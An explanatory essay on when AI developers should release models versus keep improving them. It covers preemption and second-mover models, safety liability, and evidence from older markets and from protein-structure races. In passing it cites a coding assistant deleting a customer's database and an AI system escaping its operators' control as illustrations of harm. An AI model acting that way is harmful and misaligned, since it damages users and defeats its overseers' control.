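# Quality versus speed to market in competition among AI developers

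## The release decision and what a rival changes

Companies that develop AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must decide when to stop improving each model and start selling it. Suppose one of them has just released a model. A competitor has a model nearly ready, and three more months of work would make it more accurate and less prone to serious mistakes. The competitor can release now, before customers settle with its rival, or take the three months and offer something better. Economists have worked out a good deal about which market conditions make each choice more profitable.

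The first mover is the firm that releases first, and the follower releases after it. (The word "leader" would be confusing, because the follower may have the better product.) A model version is one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, released under one name on one date. Preemption means releasing earlier than a firm would if it had no rivals, to stop a rival from being first. A follower has a second-mover advantage if it earns more than the first mover over the life of the product.

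### A firm alone in its market

Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993), in *Better Late Than Early*, describe the choice of a firm without rivals as a simple trade-off: longer development brings a better product and higher profits each year, but those profits start later. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, writes the firm's payoff as e^(−rt) · v(q(t)). Here t is the release date, q(t) is the quality reached by then, v(q) is what a product of that quality is worth, and r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the firm marks down future income. The firm should keep working while the value of its product grows faster, in proportion, than r. It should release when that growth has slowed to r:

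v′(q) · q′(t) / v(q) = r

To get a date out of this, let quality follow q(t) = 1 − e^(−γt). Quality then climbs quickly at first and levels off towards a ceiling of 1, and γ sets the speed. If value simply equals quality, the proportional gain from waiting is γ / (e^(γt) − 1), which falls to r at

t = (1/γ) · ln((γ + r)/r)

With γ = 2 and r = 0.2 a year, the best release date is after about 1.2 years of development, or a little over fourteen months, when the product has reached 91 percent of the quality ceiling. At this discount rate, a three-month delay is worthwhile only if it raises quality by at least 5.1 percent. After six months of development, another three months raise quality by 23 percent. After twelve months they raise it by 6.2 percent, just enough to justify the delay, and after fifteen by 3.5 percent, which is too little.

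AI developers differ from this picture in at least two ways. They sell one version after another, and each release has a fixed cost that covers evaluation, safety work and server set-up. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) derives a rule that such a firm should wait to release a new version until its improvement over the current one passes a threshold. A higher cost per release raises the threshold, so releases come less often and each brings a bigger improvement. Because several firms release on different schedules, a comparable frontier model arrives every few weeks. A follower that takes three more months should therefore expect rivals to release more than one new version in that time.

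Developers may also be unsure whether a model is safe, and waiting gives them time to find out. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model a single developer over two periods. The developer can release in the first period, learn from experience whether the model is safe, and withdraw it if there is a disaster. Or it can spend the first period on private testing, which catches an unsafe model only some of the time. Suppose that a disaster costs the firm four times one period's profit, that both periods count equally, and that the test catches 80 percent of unsafe models. Under their formulas, the firm should then release at once if the chance that the model is unsafe is below 24 percent, test first if it is between 24 and 56 percent, and drop the model above that. If the test caught fewer than half of unsafe models, the firm would never delay for it.

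### Before anyone has released, and after

A rival changes the decision in two ways, which belong to different moments and push in opposite directions.

A firm with a rival has to worry about releasing second. In Qi's model, the first mover gets a share α of the market, the follower gets 1 − α, and firms that release together get half each. If both plan to release on the date a lone firm would choose, either could release a day earlier and raise its share from one half to α. Its rival, foreseeing this, would release a day earlier still. The firms keep moving their dates earlier until going first is worth no more than following. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, established more generally that the threat of preemption equalizes the returns of two competing firms. They also showed that if the gain from preemption is small enough,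 both firms can wait without either preempting the other.

The cost in quality can be large. With α = 0.7 and the rates used above, the first release moves from about fourteen months to a little over two, and quality at release drops from 91 percent of the ceiling to 32 percent. (Qi's own baseline has γ = 1 and r = 0.1, which gives the same qualities at twice the time.)

Once a rival has released, this fear no longer matters, because the remaining firm can't be first. In Qi's model the follower's share is 1 − α whatever date it chooses, so its best release date is the same as for a firm with no rival. Qi derives this in the worked example, yet also states that in equilibrium both firms release together at the early date, and reads the cluster of frontier releases in November 2025 as confirmation. The model's numbers do not support that claim. A follower earns 0.21 in the model's units if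 it waits and 0.15 if it releases alongside its rival, so the equations imply one early, poor release and one late, good one.

### Why a follower gains by being different

In Qi's model, the follower gets the same share however good its product is. In most markets, a better product wins more customers or a higher price, which gives the follower another reason to take its time.

If a developer rushes out a copy of a rival's model, the two firms sell products that buyers regard as identical. While the price is above cost, either firm can take every customer by cutting its price slightly, so the other has to cut its price too. The cuts stop only when the price falls to the cost of supplying one more unit, which for an AI model is mainly the computing needed to answer a request. At that price, neither firm recovers what it spent on training.

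Differences in quality soften this contest. Economists call products vertically differentiated when all buyers rank them the same way but differ in how much they would pay for the better one. Gabszewicz and Thisse (1986), in *On the Nature of Competition with Differentiated Products*, write that buyers settle for the lesser product because they have lower incomes or care less about quality. A single AI developer can sell at both levels. OpenAI released two models on 17 November 2026, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. According to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while Sol costs $2 and $10 (tokens are the word fragments by which developers meter text). Astra is therefore four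 times as expensive as Sol, a difference that only some customers think is worth paying.

Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, worked out how this affects profits. In their model, two firms choose their qualities, observe each other's choice and then set prices. Production costs nothing, and richer buyers will pay more for the same improvement. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 1 to 3, and the quality scores are 1 for buying nothing, 2 for the lesser product and 3 for the better one. The model's formulas give prices of 0.17 for the lesser product and 0.56 for the better one, which wins five buyers in six and earns about seventeen times as much. If the better product's score rises to 4, the prices rise to 0.33 and 0.83, and the firm with the lesser product doubles its revenue without changing its product. If the two qualities are equal,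 both prices are zero.

So a first mover, too, is better off if its rival improves on the product than if it copies it. But the model treats quality as free and instantaneous, so it explains why firms want to differ but not when they should release. The result also requires exactly two firms. With three or more, at least two choose the highest quality available and everyone's profit falls to zero, which makes the model hard to apply to a market with several frontier developers. Dutta and colleagues added time to the two-firm case and found a "maturation equilibrium", in which one firm releases early at low quality and the other waits, releases a better product and earns more.

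### Safety that buyers value and external harm

If waiting can be profitable because it improves the product, it matters whether buyers count safety as part of quality. Sometimes they do, and safety then works like any other quality. For example, a coding assistant that deletes a customer's database harms the person who pays for it. The customer notices, and will pay more for an assistant that doesn't do this.

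When a model helps a paying customer break into a stranger's computer, the customer gets what they wanted, but the victim had no part in the sale. This is external harm, which falls on people who are neither seller nor buyer and is therefore not reflected in the price. Choi and colleagues measure it as the gap between the damage to society and the part for which the firm is liable. They also distinguish malfunctions from malicious use, but this does not quite match the distinction between harm to customers and external harm. An AI system that escaped its operators' control would count as a malfunction, and it could hurt a great many people who had never bought anything.

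Qi assumes that further development reduces external harm until a perfect model causes none. On that assumption, the harm makes surprisingly little difference to when a lone firm should release. In the running example, society would prefer it to release after about sixteen months instead of fourteen, a small gap compared with the year of development lost to preemption. But the assumption is doubtful for misuse. A model that is better at finding flaws in software may be more useful to attackers as well as buyers, so a follower that spends three months on such improvements may release a more dangerous model than it would have at the start.

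### Five conditions

Whether a follower should hurry or wait, and whether anyone else benefits if it waits, depends on five things.

1. How much of the market remains for the follower. What a firm still earns if a rival gets there first is its second prize, and in a winner-take-all race it is zero. Choi and colleagues name several forces that shrink it in AI. Users' prompts and corrections help the first mover improve its model, and an assistant that has learned a customer's habits is costly to replace. A small second prize makes preemption fiercer before release. After release, what counts is whether the prize shrinks as the follower waits. If customers drift away at a rate of 80 percent a year, this acts like an addition to the discount rate, and the best date in the running example falls from fourteen months to under seven.

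2. How fast waiting improves the product. The follower has to compare the next three months' gain with the cost of delay, and past progress is a poor guide where returns diminish. The expense of the improvement matters as well, in a direction that few would guess. Hoppe-Wewetzer and Lehmann-Grube (2001), in *Second-Mover Advantages in Dynamic Quality Competition*, found that when better quality is cheap to develop, firms race to be first and end up with equal profits. When it is expensive, they play a waiting game that the follower wins, and its advantage grows with the expense.

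3. How much buyers differ in what they would pay for quality. If all of them would pay about the same, there is little room for two products at two prices. In an example that Dutta and colleagues computed, the patient follower comes out ahead only if buyers are diverse enough; otherwise the firms race.

4. Whether buyers can see the quality. The models above take it for granted that they can. The reception of GPT-6.2 suggests more caution: Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that early testers met unproductive loops, tasks that the models ended too soon and confusing answers, despite impressive benchmark scores. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. A follower that spends three months on reliability earns nothing from it if customers choose by benchmark scores that do not register the difference.

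5. Who bears the harm. A firm that pays for the damage its model does has a reason to delay a dangerous release even if its customers are indifferent. Full liability is not always the right amount, because a firm also fails to collect all the good that its product does. In the model of Choi and colleagues, if buyers gain as much from a safe product as the firm earns, a lone developer picks the socially best date when it is liable for half the damage. With a competitor in the market, the same liability can still leave both firms releasing too early, since each of them also wants to be first.

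## Two firms and one improving technology: when the second to release earns more

A firm that releases second loses months of sales and may lose some customers for good. It earns more than the first firm only if a better product brings in enough to make up for these losses. Two results from the 1980s help explain when that happens, but one leaves out time and the other leaves out quality.

### Prices without time, timing without quality

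In Shaked and Sutton's model, the firm with the better product earns more. Kuhn (2000), in *Low Quality Leadership in Vertically Differentiated Duopoly*, explains that if a better product costs no more to supply, its seller can always match the rival's price and take every customer, so it can earn at least as much as the rival. But if quality takes time to develop, the firm that wants the better product has to let its rival sell alone for a while.

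*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) describes a timing problem that goes back to Reinganum's work in 1981 and that Fudenberg and Tirole also studied. Two rivals can install a technology that cuts their costs, and the price of installing it falls every year. The first to install it takes business from the other and gains more from the technology than the second will. In Reinganum's version, the firms commit to installation dates in advance. One then installs early and the other late, and the early one earns more.

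In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, each firm can watch its rival and change its plans, so preemption brings the first installation forward. Installing that early costs the first firm so much that it ends up no better off than its rival. The second firm installs on the same late date as before, because its own calculation has not changed.

Fudenberg and Tirole showed that the equal-profits result holds for two firms but does not extend to larger numbers. In their model, a firm that waits gets the same technology at a lower price, so the second firm can catch up with the first but can't overtake it.

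### One technology, two release dates

Dutta and colleagues combined the two ideas in a 1993 working paper, which became a journal article in 1995. In their model, two firms get a new technology at the same time, and its quality rises at a constant rate of one, so a product released at time x has quality x. Each firm releases once, with the best quality available that day, and development takes time but no money. Once both products are on sale, profits depend only on the gap between their qualities. As the gap widens, the firm with the better product earns more, while the other may earn more or less, depending on the market.

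The solution starts with the follower. Suppose the first mover has released at x. If the follower waits for a further time g, its product will be better by g, and it will earn a profit D(g) that starts later. Writing δ for the discount rate (r in the earlier formulas), it should choose the g that maximizes

e^(−δg) · D(g)

If profit rises in proportion to the quality gap, the follower's best wait is 1/δ. This doesn't depend on when the first firm releases, so the follower always waits equally long and ends up ahead by the same amount. Anything that brings the first release forward therefore brings the second forward too, and lowers the quality of both products.

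δ should include both the discount rate and the risk that something newer displaces both products. With a discount rate of 20 percent a year and no such risk, the best wait, 1/δ, is five years, which no AI developer would contemplate. If displacement happens at a rate of 80 percent a year, δ rises to 1 and the best wait falls to one year. A three-month wait is best only if δ is 4, as in a market where products become obsolete within months. At that rate, a three-month delay reduces the present value of a given stream of income by 63 percent.

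Knowing how long the follower will wait, a firm can work out what each position is worth. Let R(x) be the profit from selling alone with quality x, let g* be the follower's best wait, and let D(−g*) be the profit of the lesser product once both are on sale. (R and D are scaled so that each stands for the value of receiving that profit for ever.) Going first at x is worth L(x), and following a firm that went first at x is worth F(x):

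L(x) = e^(−δx) · [(1 − e^(−δg*)) · R(x) + e^(−δg*) · D(−g*)]

F(x) = e^(−δx) · e^(−δg*) · D(g*)

The first term in the square brackets is what the first mover earns while alone in the market, and the second is what it earns later as the firm with the lesser product. F falls steadily because a later first release means a later second one. L rises at first because a better product earns more while the first mover is alone, then falls as the delay begins to outweigh the improvement. Discounting shrinks both curves in the same way. Apart from that, F is constant and L grows with x, so the curves can cross only once. Following is worth more before the crossing, and going first is worth more after it.

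The outcome depends on whether L peaks before or after that crossing. If the crossing comes first, the first firm to release earns more than the second at the peak of L. Each firm therefore tries to preempt the other, which moves the first release earlier, to the crossing, where both firms earn the same. This is Fudenberg and Tirole's outcome, with a better product for the second firm.

If the peak comes first, the outcome is a maturation equilibrium. One firm releases at the peak of L, the best date for going first. Its rival doesn't want to release earlier, because following is worth more at that date. The first mover would also rather follow, but it can do so only if its rival releases first. If it expects its rival to wait, releasing at the peak is its best choice.

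### A worked example

To see which case applies, Dutta and colleagues work through a market like Shaked and Sutton's. Buyers differ in how much they would pay for one more unit of quality, and these amounts run evenly from a to b. Each buyer takes one unit from one of the firms. When the qualities differ by g, price competition gives:

- for the better product, a price of (2b − a)g/3 and a profit of (2b − a)²g/9
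- for the lesser product, a price of (b − 2a)g/3 and a profit of (b − 2a)²g/9

Both firms' profits grow with the quality gap, so here the first mover also gains when the follower improves its product further. A firm selling alone earns b²x/4.

Suppose b = 1, δ = 1 and a = 0, so that some buyers don't care about quality. A firm without a rival would release at time 1. A first mover that expects a follower prefers to release earlier, at 0.74, because its income after the follower arrives depends only on the gap, and waiting delays that income without raising it. The curves cross at 0.78, just after the peak, and the result is a maturation equilibrium.

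The first mover releases at 0.74 and sells to the half of buyers who care most about quality, at a price of 0.37. The follower releases at 1.74, charges 0.67 and sells to two thirds of buyers, including all of the first mover's original customers. The first mover cuts its price to 0.33 and sells to the remaining third, who care least about quality. From then on the follower earns four times as much as the first mover. But what the first mover earned before the follower arrived almost makes up the difference, so the follower earns only 3.5 percent more over the whole life of the products.

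When a = 0.2, every buyer cares at least somewhat about quality. The first mover would like to release at 0.91, where it would earn 19 percent more than the follower. Each firm therefore wants to be first, and preemption brings the first release forward to 0.74 and the second from 1.91 to 1.74, where the two firms earn the same. The first product loses 18 percent of its quality and the second about 8 percent. In Qi's model, where a follower could not enlarge its share by building something better, preemption reduced the first product's quality by almost two-thirds. The reduction is smaller here because a firm loses less by coming second.

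Dutta and colleagues express the condition for maturation as an upper limit on a/b, and their formulas put it at

a/b ≤ 2 − 1.5 · √(e − 1) ≈ 0.034

So the buyer who cares most about quality has to value it about thirty times as highly as the buyer who cares least. Even then the follower's advantage is small, rising from zero at the limit to 3.5 percent at a = 0, the lowest possible value of a. The general argument depends only on the shapes of the two curves, and the follower's advantage could be much larger in a market with different demand. But the example gives little reason to expect a large second-mover advantage when improvement is free.

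### Which firm has to go first

In a maturation equilibrium, each firm would like the other to go first, and if the firms are identical, nothing determines which one will. Dutta and colleagues therefore consider the case where one firm already sells an older product that the new one will make worthless. This incumbent has a reason to delay, since it keeps earning profits from the old product until either firm releases the new one. That suggests the newcomer would probably go first.

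They argue that if the incumbent's existing profits are modest, it releases first and earns less than the newcomer. The newcomer has no existing profits to protect, so its best date for going first comes earlier than the incumbent's. If it lets that date pass without releasing, the incumbent can only conclude that it intends to follow. The incumbent's best reply is then to go first and accept the smaller profit. The incumbent can't use delay to make the newcomer go first, because everyone expects it to delay anyway, so waiting doesn't reveal whether it intends to follow. The order reverses only when the existing profits are large, because the incumbent would then wait so long that the newcomer does better by going first.

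Another kind of incumbent sells a similar product in a neighbouring market and knows the customers better than a newcomer does. It can earn more from the new product, especially while it is the only seller, so it loses more by waiting and releases first. It still earns less overall than the newcomer unless its advantage is large.

This reasoning depends on strong assumptions about the firms. The incumbent has to know when its rival would have liked to release and interpret a missed date as a deliberate choice, although in practice the rival may simply be late.

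### Buyers who can refuse, and improvement that costs money

Every buyer in the worked example has to buy from one of the two firms. When a = 0, the first mover's customers value its product at 0.25 at most but pay 0.33 for it, so all of them would be better off buying nothing.

Hoppe describes the same game with buyers who can choose not to buy. If improvement costs nothing, the game is always a race to be first, however diverse the buyers are. When tastes run from 0 to 1, the maturation equilibrium of the original example disappears. The first mover would like to release at 0.96, but preemption brings the date forward to 0.71. The follower releases at 1.57, and the two firms earn equal profits.

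Costly development brings it back. Hoppe is the Hoppe-Wewetzer of the 2001 article on second-mover advantages, and the survey explains how that model works. Until it releases, each firm pays λ times the quality it has reached, per unit of time, so that further progress becomes steadily more expensive. The switch from a race to the waiting game that Hoppe-Wewetzer and Lehmann-Grube found comes at a single value of λ, which a numerical search located. Solving the payoff formulas for three values of λ, again with δ = 1, gives these results:

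| Development cost (λ) | First release | Second release | First mover's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.57 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 1.02 | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.003 | 0.016 |

Expensive development favours the follower, even though it does more development, because it shortens the time the first mover has the market to itself. When improvement is free, the follower keeps developing for longer, and the first mover sells alone for 0.86 units of time. At λ = 1, the cost of development makes the follower release sooner, and that period shrinks to 0.15. The first mover then has the inferior product for nearly all the time it is on sale.

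Each release date in this model corresponds to a level of quality, so the table also shows how good the products are. At the highest cost of improvement, the follower earns nearly six times as much as the first mover, but its product has less than a seventh of the quality it reaches when improvement is free. Both firms can release poor products even when the second-mover advantage is large, so an AI developer's customers can infer very little about quality from the size of that advantage.

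In a later article, *Innovation timing games* (2005), Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube reach the same conclusion about better products. They also find that if waiting lowers a firm's production costs but leaves its product unchanged, the second firm to release earns more, whatever the development cost. An AI developer that spent its three extra months making a model cheaper to run would be closer to this case.

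In *Sequential Entry in a Vertically Differentiated Duopoly* (Lambertini and Tedeschi, 2003), the first mover can earn more than the follower even though development is costly. The follower learns of the new product only when the first mover releases it, and then has to start from nothing and pay the same development costs. To overtake the first mover on quality, it has to spend longer on development than the first mover did, and the first mover sells alone all that time. When quality is expensive and buyers will not pay much for it, the first mover releases the lesser product, and its profits from selling alone can more than make up for its weaker position later. Lambertini and Tedeschi attribute the different conclusion of Dutta and colleagues to the shape of the cost function, but whether the follower has to start from nothing seems at least as important. An AI developer whose own model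 is nearly finished resembles the follower in Dutta and colleagues' analysis, while one surprised by a new kind of product resembles the follower in Lambertini and Tedeschi's.

The better product may also cost more to supply, as when a large AI model needs more computing for every answer. Kuhn shows that the firm with the lower-quality product can then earn more if buyers mainly want the basic function and would pay little for anything beyond it. In such a market, a follower has no reason to spend extra months on quality.

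Customers' habits can also shorten the follower's wait. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, add a switching cost that grows with the time a customer has used the first product. A very early first release can then hurt the follower, because customers have had longer to get used to the first product. In their example, the firms race and earn equal profits. But the example also assumes that improvement is free, so we would expect a race from Hoppe's result even without switching costs.

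### Uncertain progress and quality that buyers can't see

So far we have assumed that both firms know exactly how good the technology will be on any future date. Real development is less predictable, and whether this helps the follower depends on what is uncertain. Hoppe reports that when a firm's own research raises quality by chance, as in a 1993 model by Chikte and Deshmukh, the firms always compete to be first.

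The result changes when nobody knows whether the new product is worth having until the first release. Hoppe modelled this case in 2000. The innovation raises profits with probability p and is otherwise useless. The follower waits to see whether the first mover benefits, and adopts only if it does. If p is high, the firms race as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. Below a certain value of p, the follower earns more, because learning from the first mover's experience is worth more than the lead. A slight fall in p across that value can even raise both firms' profits, because it ends a race that was reducing them.

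A developer can learn from a rival's release whether customers want a product and what goes wrong with it. Knowing what goes wrong is relevant to safety, since the follower can fix faults that the first mover's customers discovered. The follower can benefit from these lessons without a long period of extra development, as long as it has not yet committed itself.

A race can also slow when firms are unsure whether their rival is able to innovate. Hendricks found, in work that Hoppe reviews, that releasing early to beat the rival then no longer uses up the whole gain from going first.

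Buyers also have to recognize the better product when it arrives. Suppose they take time to notice the follower's higher quality and until then treat the two products as identical, so that price competition leaves neither firm with a profit. In the a = 0 example of Dutta and colleagues, with δ at 1 a year, a two-week delay is enough to turn the maturation equilibrium into a race, because the follower's margin is so thin that losing a few days' profits removes it. Where the margin is wider, the follower can withstand a longer delay, but it still has a reason to invest in tests and demonstrations that make the improvement visible on the day of release.

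### More than one release

AI developers release one version after another, but each firm in this model releases only once. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that repeated innovation matters a great deal in practice and leave it for later work. They allow the first mover's product to keep improving after release, but more slowly than the version the follower is still developing. If the first mover learns faster from its customers than the follower does from private development, the follower never gains a quality lead and has no reason to wait.

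Repeated adoption can eliminate the follower's advantage. Riordan and Salant (1994) model two firms that compete on price and can repeatedly adopt an improving technology. In their model, the same firm makes every adoption, and the threat that its rival will adopt first reduces its total profit to zero. They add that this result need not hold under other forms of competition, for example if firms choose quantities and let the market set the price.

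Baron (2020), in *Vertical differentiation, product innovation, and dynamic competition*, gets a wider range of outcomes. In each period, two firms with products of different quality decide whether to spend money on an improvement that may or may not succeed. Three patterns can last:

- One firm keeps innovating and the other coasts, living off the growing difference between their products.
- The firm with the lesser product innovates in order to leap past the other.
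- Both innovate, which happens only when the available improvements are very attractive.

The price formulas from the worked example help to explain why. With tastes from 0 to 1, the firm with the better product earns four-ninths of the quality gap and the other firm earns one-ninth. If the gap is 1 and the trailing firm improves its product by 0.5, the gap halves and the firm's profit falls from 0.11 to 0.06. If it draws level, it earns nothing. To earn more than it did at the start, it has to improve by more than 1.25, which puts it more than 0.25 ahead. If the leading firm improves by 1 instead, the trailing firm's profit doubles even though its product hasn't changed. If both improve by the same amount, the gap stays the same and neither earns back what it spent on the improvement.

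Baron accordingly finds that the trailing firm never innovates just to narrow the gap. The firm that doesn't innovate can even earn more than the firm with the better product, partly because it saves the cost of innovation. For a developer with three more months, matching a rival's model is therefore the worst use of the time. The extra time is worthwhile if it makes the model much better than the rival's, or better at something the rival's customers would pay more for.

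Baron's motivating example is the rivalry in personal computer processors between Intel and AMD, which together had 95 percent of the market. Intel usually had the faster chips and held more than two-thirds of sales, but AMD, under its chief executive Jerry Sanders, tried to outdo it. AMD spent more than twice the share of its sales on innovation that Intel did, although Intel spent over four times as much in total. For most of the period AMD's profits were flat, and its share price barely moved for a decade until its Athlon processor succeeded. Baron asks whether AMD would have earned more by settling for the lower end of the market, which might have been better for Intel too. Customers would probably have been worse off because of higher prices, though the effect on the pace of progress is less clear. Baron cites an estimate by Goettler and Gordon that AMD's presence slowed Intel's rate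 of innovation by 4.2 percent.

### Evidence from older markets

The evidence Hoppe collects suggests that both preemption and successful following occur. Genesove studied American daily newspapers between 1964 and 1967, when offset printing presses were spreading. In towns where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new press, as one would expect if fear of a rival had been hastening adoption.

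Golder and Tellis examined 50 product markets and found that late movers did better on average. Almost half of the pioneers had failed. Earlier studies had left out many of these failures, which made going first look safer than it was. Shankar and colleagues followed 13 drug brands in two categories and found that a late entrant with an innovative product could sell at least as much as the pioneer. But Lilien and Yoon, with data on 112 new industrial products in France, found that followers did better the earlier they entered. A follower needs to improve on the pioneer's product and release it while there is still room in the market.

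None of these studies measures the quantities in the models, such as the cost of improvement or the spread of buyers' tastes. They show that late entrants often win, but not that they won because they waited. Some may have won because they had more money or a better sales force.

The first handheld computers, sold as personal digital assistants, were an early opportunity to apply the theory to a single industry. Developers had to choose a release date and a level of performance without knowing how many people would want one. In a duopoly model based on the industry's first competitors, two identical firms release products at different times and with different levels of performance, much as in a maturation equilibrium. When the firms differ, the one that expects a larger market or is better at developing products releases first. Whether the first firm's product also performs better depends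 on how strongly demand responds to performance.

This helps explain why some pioneers stay ahead while others lose their markets to later entrants. A firm may release early because it is good at development or because it is too optimistic about demand, and the early date is a good sign about the product only in the first case.

Apple released the Newton in 1993, before it performed well enough. It was supposed to read its owner's handwriting but often misread it. Palm released the Pilot three years later. The Pilot was smaller and cheaper, and its users had to learn a simplified alphabet that it could recognize reliably. It had fewer features than the Newton, but it dependably did what buyers wanted, and it sold well. Apple discontinued the Newton in 1998.

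## Protein structures: a measured trade-off between speed and quality

The evidence from older markets doesn't show how much quality a firm gives up because it fears being second. Measuring that requires many similar projects, a record of who was competing with whom, and a quality score that doesn't depend on sales. Structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, has all three. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the field to test whether scientists do worse work when a rival might publish first.

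### What the Protein Data Bank records

To find a protein's structure, a scientist usually grows the protein into crystals, fires X-rays at them and works out from the scattered rays where the atoms are. Better crystals give more detailed data, and further adjustment gives a model that fits the data more closely, but both take time. Journals require authors to upload their structures to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began with seven entries in 1971 and held nearly 150,000 by the end of the study. From its records, Hill and Stein measured four things for 20,434 newly solved structures:

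- Quality combines three scores: how fine a detail the X-ray data show, how well the model predicts data that the scientist set aside while fitting it, and how many of its bond angles are implausible. The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so authors can't inflate them.
- Completion time runs from the day the scientist collected the X-ray data to the day of the upload. It includes writing the paper but leaves out growing the crystals, which is often the slowest step.
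- Competition means that two teams had both uploaded the same or a very similar protein before either structure became public.
- Potential is the attention that a structure could be expected to attract before anyone had solved it. Hill and Stein predicted it from characteristics such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers about the protein. The prediction is rough and explains about 18 percent of the variation in how papers ranked by citations.

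### When to stop improving a result

In Hill and Stein's model, two scientists may be working on the same project, and neither can see how far the other has got. A project with potential P reaches quality Q(m) after m years of work. The first to finish receives θ₁ times the project's value and the second receives θ₂ times its value, which is less. If π is the chance of finishing first, each scientist chooses m to maximize

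e^(−rm) · P · Q(m) · [π · θ₁ + (1 − π) · θ₂]

More work raises Q but lowers π. Let g be the probability that there is a rival at all, and suppose that the rival is equally likely to have started at any time from Δ years before the scientist to Δ years after. When both work for the same length of time, the best stopping point satisfies

Q′(m) / Q(m) = r + (g / 2Δ) · (θ₁ − θ₂) / [θ₁ − g(θ₁ − θ₂)/2]

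The last term is the extra loss from waiting when a rival may finish first. Without it, this is the rule for a firm alone in its market. The term is larger when a rival is more likely, when rivals start close together and when the second prize is small. It is zero if both prizes are equal.

P cancels out of the condition, so a project's importance doesn't directly affect how long a scientist spends on it. Importance has an indirect effect because scientists invest more in starting a promising project, which raises g. The model therefore predicts that the most important projects attract the most rivals and suffer the most from haste.

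### How much quality scientists gave up

The data fit this prediction. Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with structures at the 10th. About 6 percent of the less promising structures ended in a race, and the promising ones did so 3.8 percentage points more often. Scientists typically took 1.8 years to finish a less promising structure and about two and a half months less to finish a promising one. The promising structures were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

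When Hill and Stein controlled for a protein's size, which strongly predicts quality, the effect shrank by only about a tenth, so it probably doesn't arise just because promising proteins are harder to solve. The difference in quality also appeared among projects by the same lead scientist, which means it doesn't arise merely because careless scientists choose prominent topics.

Structural-genomics groups offer a stronger check because they have less reason to race. These publicly funded teams try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and make the results available. They published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, while other scientists published on 83 percent. If structures of promising proteins were worse only because those proteins are harder to solve, quality should fall as steeply in these groups as elsewhere.

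For the least promising proteins, structural-genomics groups and other scientists produced work of similar quality. From the 10th to the 90th percentile of potential, quality fell by 0.4 standard deviations more for the other scientists than for the structural-genomics groups. The structural-genomics groups also spent more time on promising proteins, while the other scientists spent less.

Quality also fell somewhat with potential in the structural-genomics groups. These groups may feel some competition too, in which case the full effect of competition is closer to 0.7. If the decline instead reflects difficulties that a protein's size doesn't capture, 0.4 is the better estimate. Hill and Stein prefer 0.4 and consider it a conservative lower bound. This estimate assumes that hidden difficulties affect both kinds of scientist equally, which is hard to verify because the structural-genomics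 groups mostly chose smaller and less-studied proteins.

The most direct comparison gives a weaker result. Scientists whose projects ended in a race finished about five months sooner than others, but the quality of their structures was almost the same. Hill and Stein attribute the small difference in quality to their measure of competition, which records whether a rival was actually close behind. Scientists don't always know this, so they can rush when they have no rival or take their time when they have one.

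To get around this problem, they used the fact that human proteins attract more rivals because of their medical uses. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to end in a race. The corresponding estimates are that completion was about two months faster and quality was 0.2 standard deviations lower. This supports a causal reading only if human proteins don't differ in some other way that affects quality. If anything, they were slightly simpler than other proteins on the available measures of size.

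Hill and Stein also randomly assigned 309 structural biologists to read different versions of a hypothetical project. Those who read that a rival was almost certain said they would submit a paper after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who read that a rival was very unlikely. They also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, which lowered an index of six precautions by 3.4 percent. Researchers in nine other fields also said they would hurry, and in most fields they said they would check less. These answers are good evidence that fear of a rival causes haste, but weaker evidence of how much quality is lost.

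### The cost of doing the work again

Hill and Stein looked at the best version of each structure ever uploaded and found that later scientists had recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to racing. But the best version came out about four years after the first on average, and producing it usually meant growing new crystals and starting again.

In their example, a team could produce a detailed structure in a year but rushes out a coarser one in six months. A second team then needs a full year to produce the detailed structure, so it arrives after eighteen months instead of twelve. Until then, the coarse structure may be good enough to show what the protein does but not to design a drug that binds to it. By one published rule of thumb, the X-ray data for about 35 percent of the structures from outside the structural-genomics groups were too coarse for drug design.

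Hill and Stein estimate that improving low-quality structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The lower figure multiplies 18,963 repeat structures by $80,000 each, and the higher one multiplies 54,816 by $160,000. The higher count includes repeats that brought no improvement, so the lower figure seems a better guide to the cost of rushing. Even the lower figure assumes nobody would have needed to repeat the work if the first team had taken its time. But neither figure includes what drug developers and others lose by waiting years for a better structure.

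Rivalry may also make scientists work harder and publish sooner. Hill and Stein did not measure those benefits, so they do not conclude that science has too much competition.

### What the second team still gets

Scientists rush because they expect to lose something by finishing second. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures how much they actually lose. It covers 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which the losing team had uploaded its structure before the winner's became public. Uploads stay secret until publication, so the losers could not have seen the winner's structure before finishing their own.

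In March 2013, for example, a team at the University of California, Irvine, uploaded the structure of a protein complex, and a team at Leiden University uploaded essentially the same structure a week later. The Irvine team's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years. The Leiden team's structure became public two months after Irvine's, and the team's paper, in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*, received 39.

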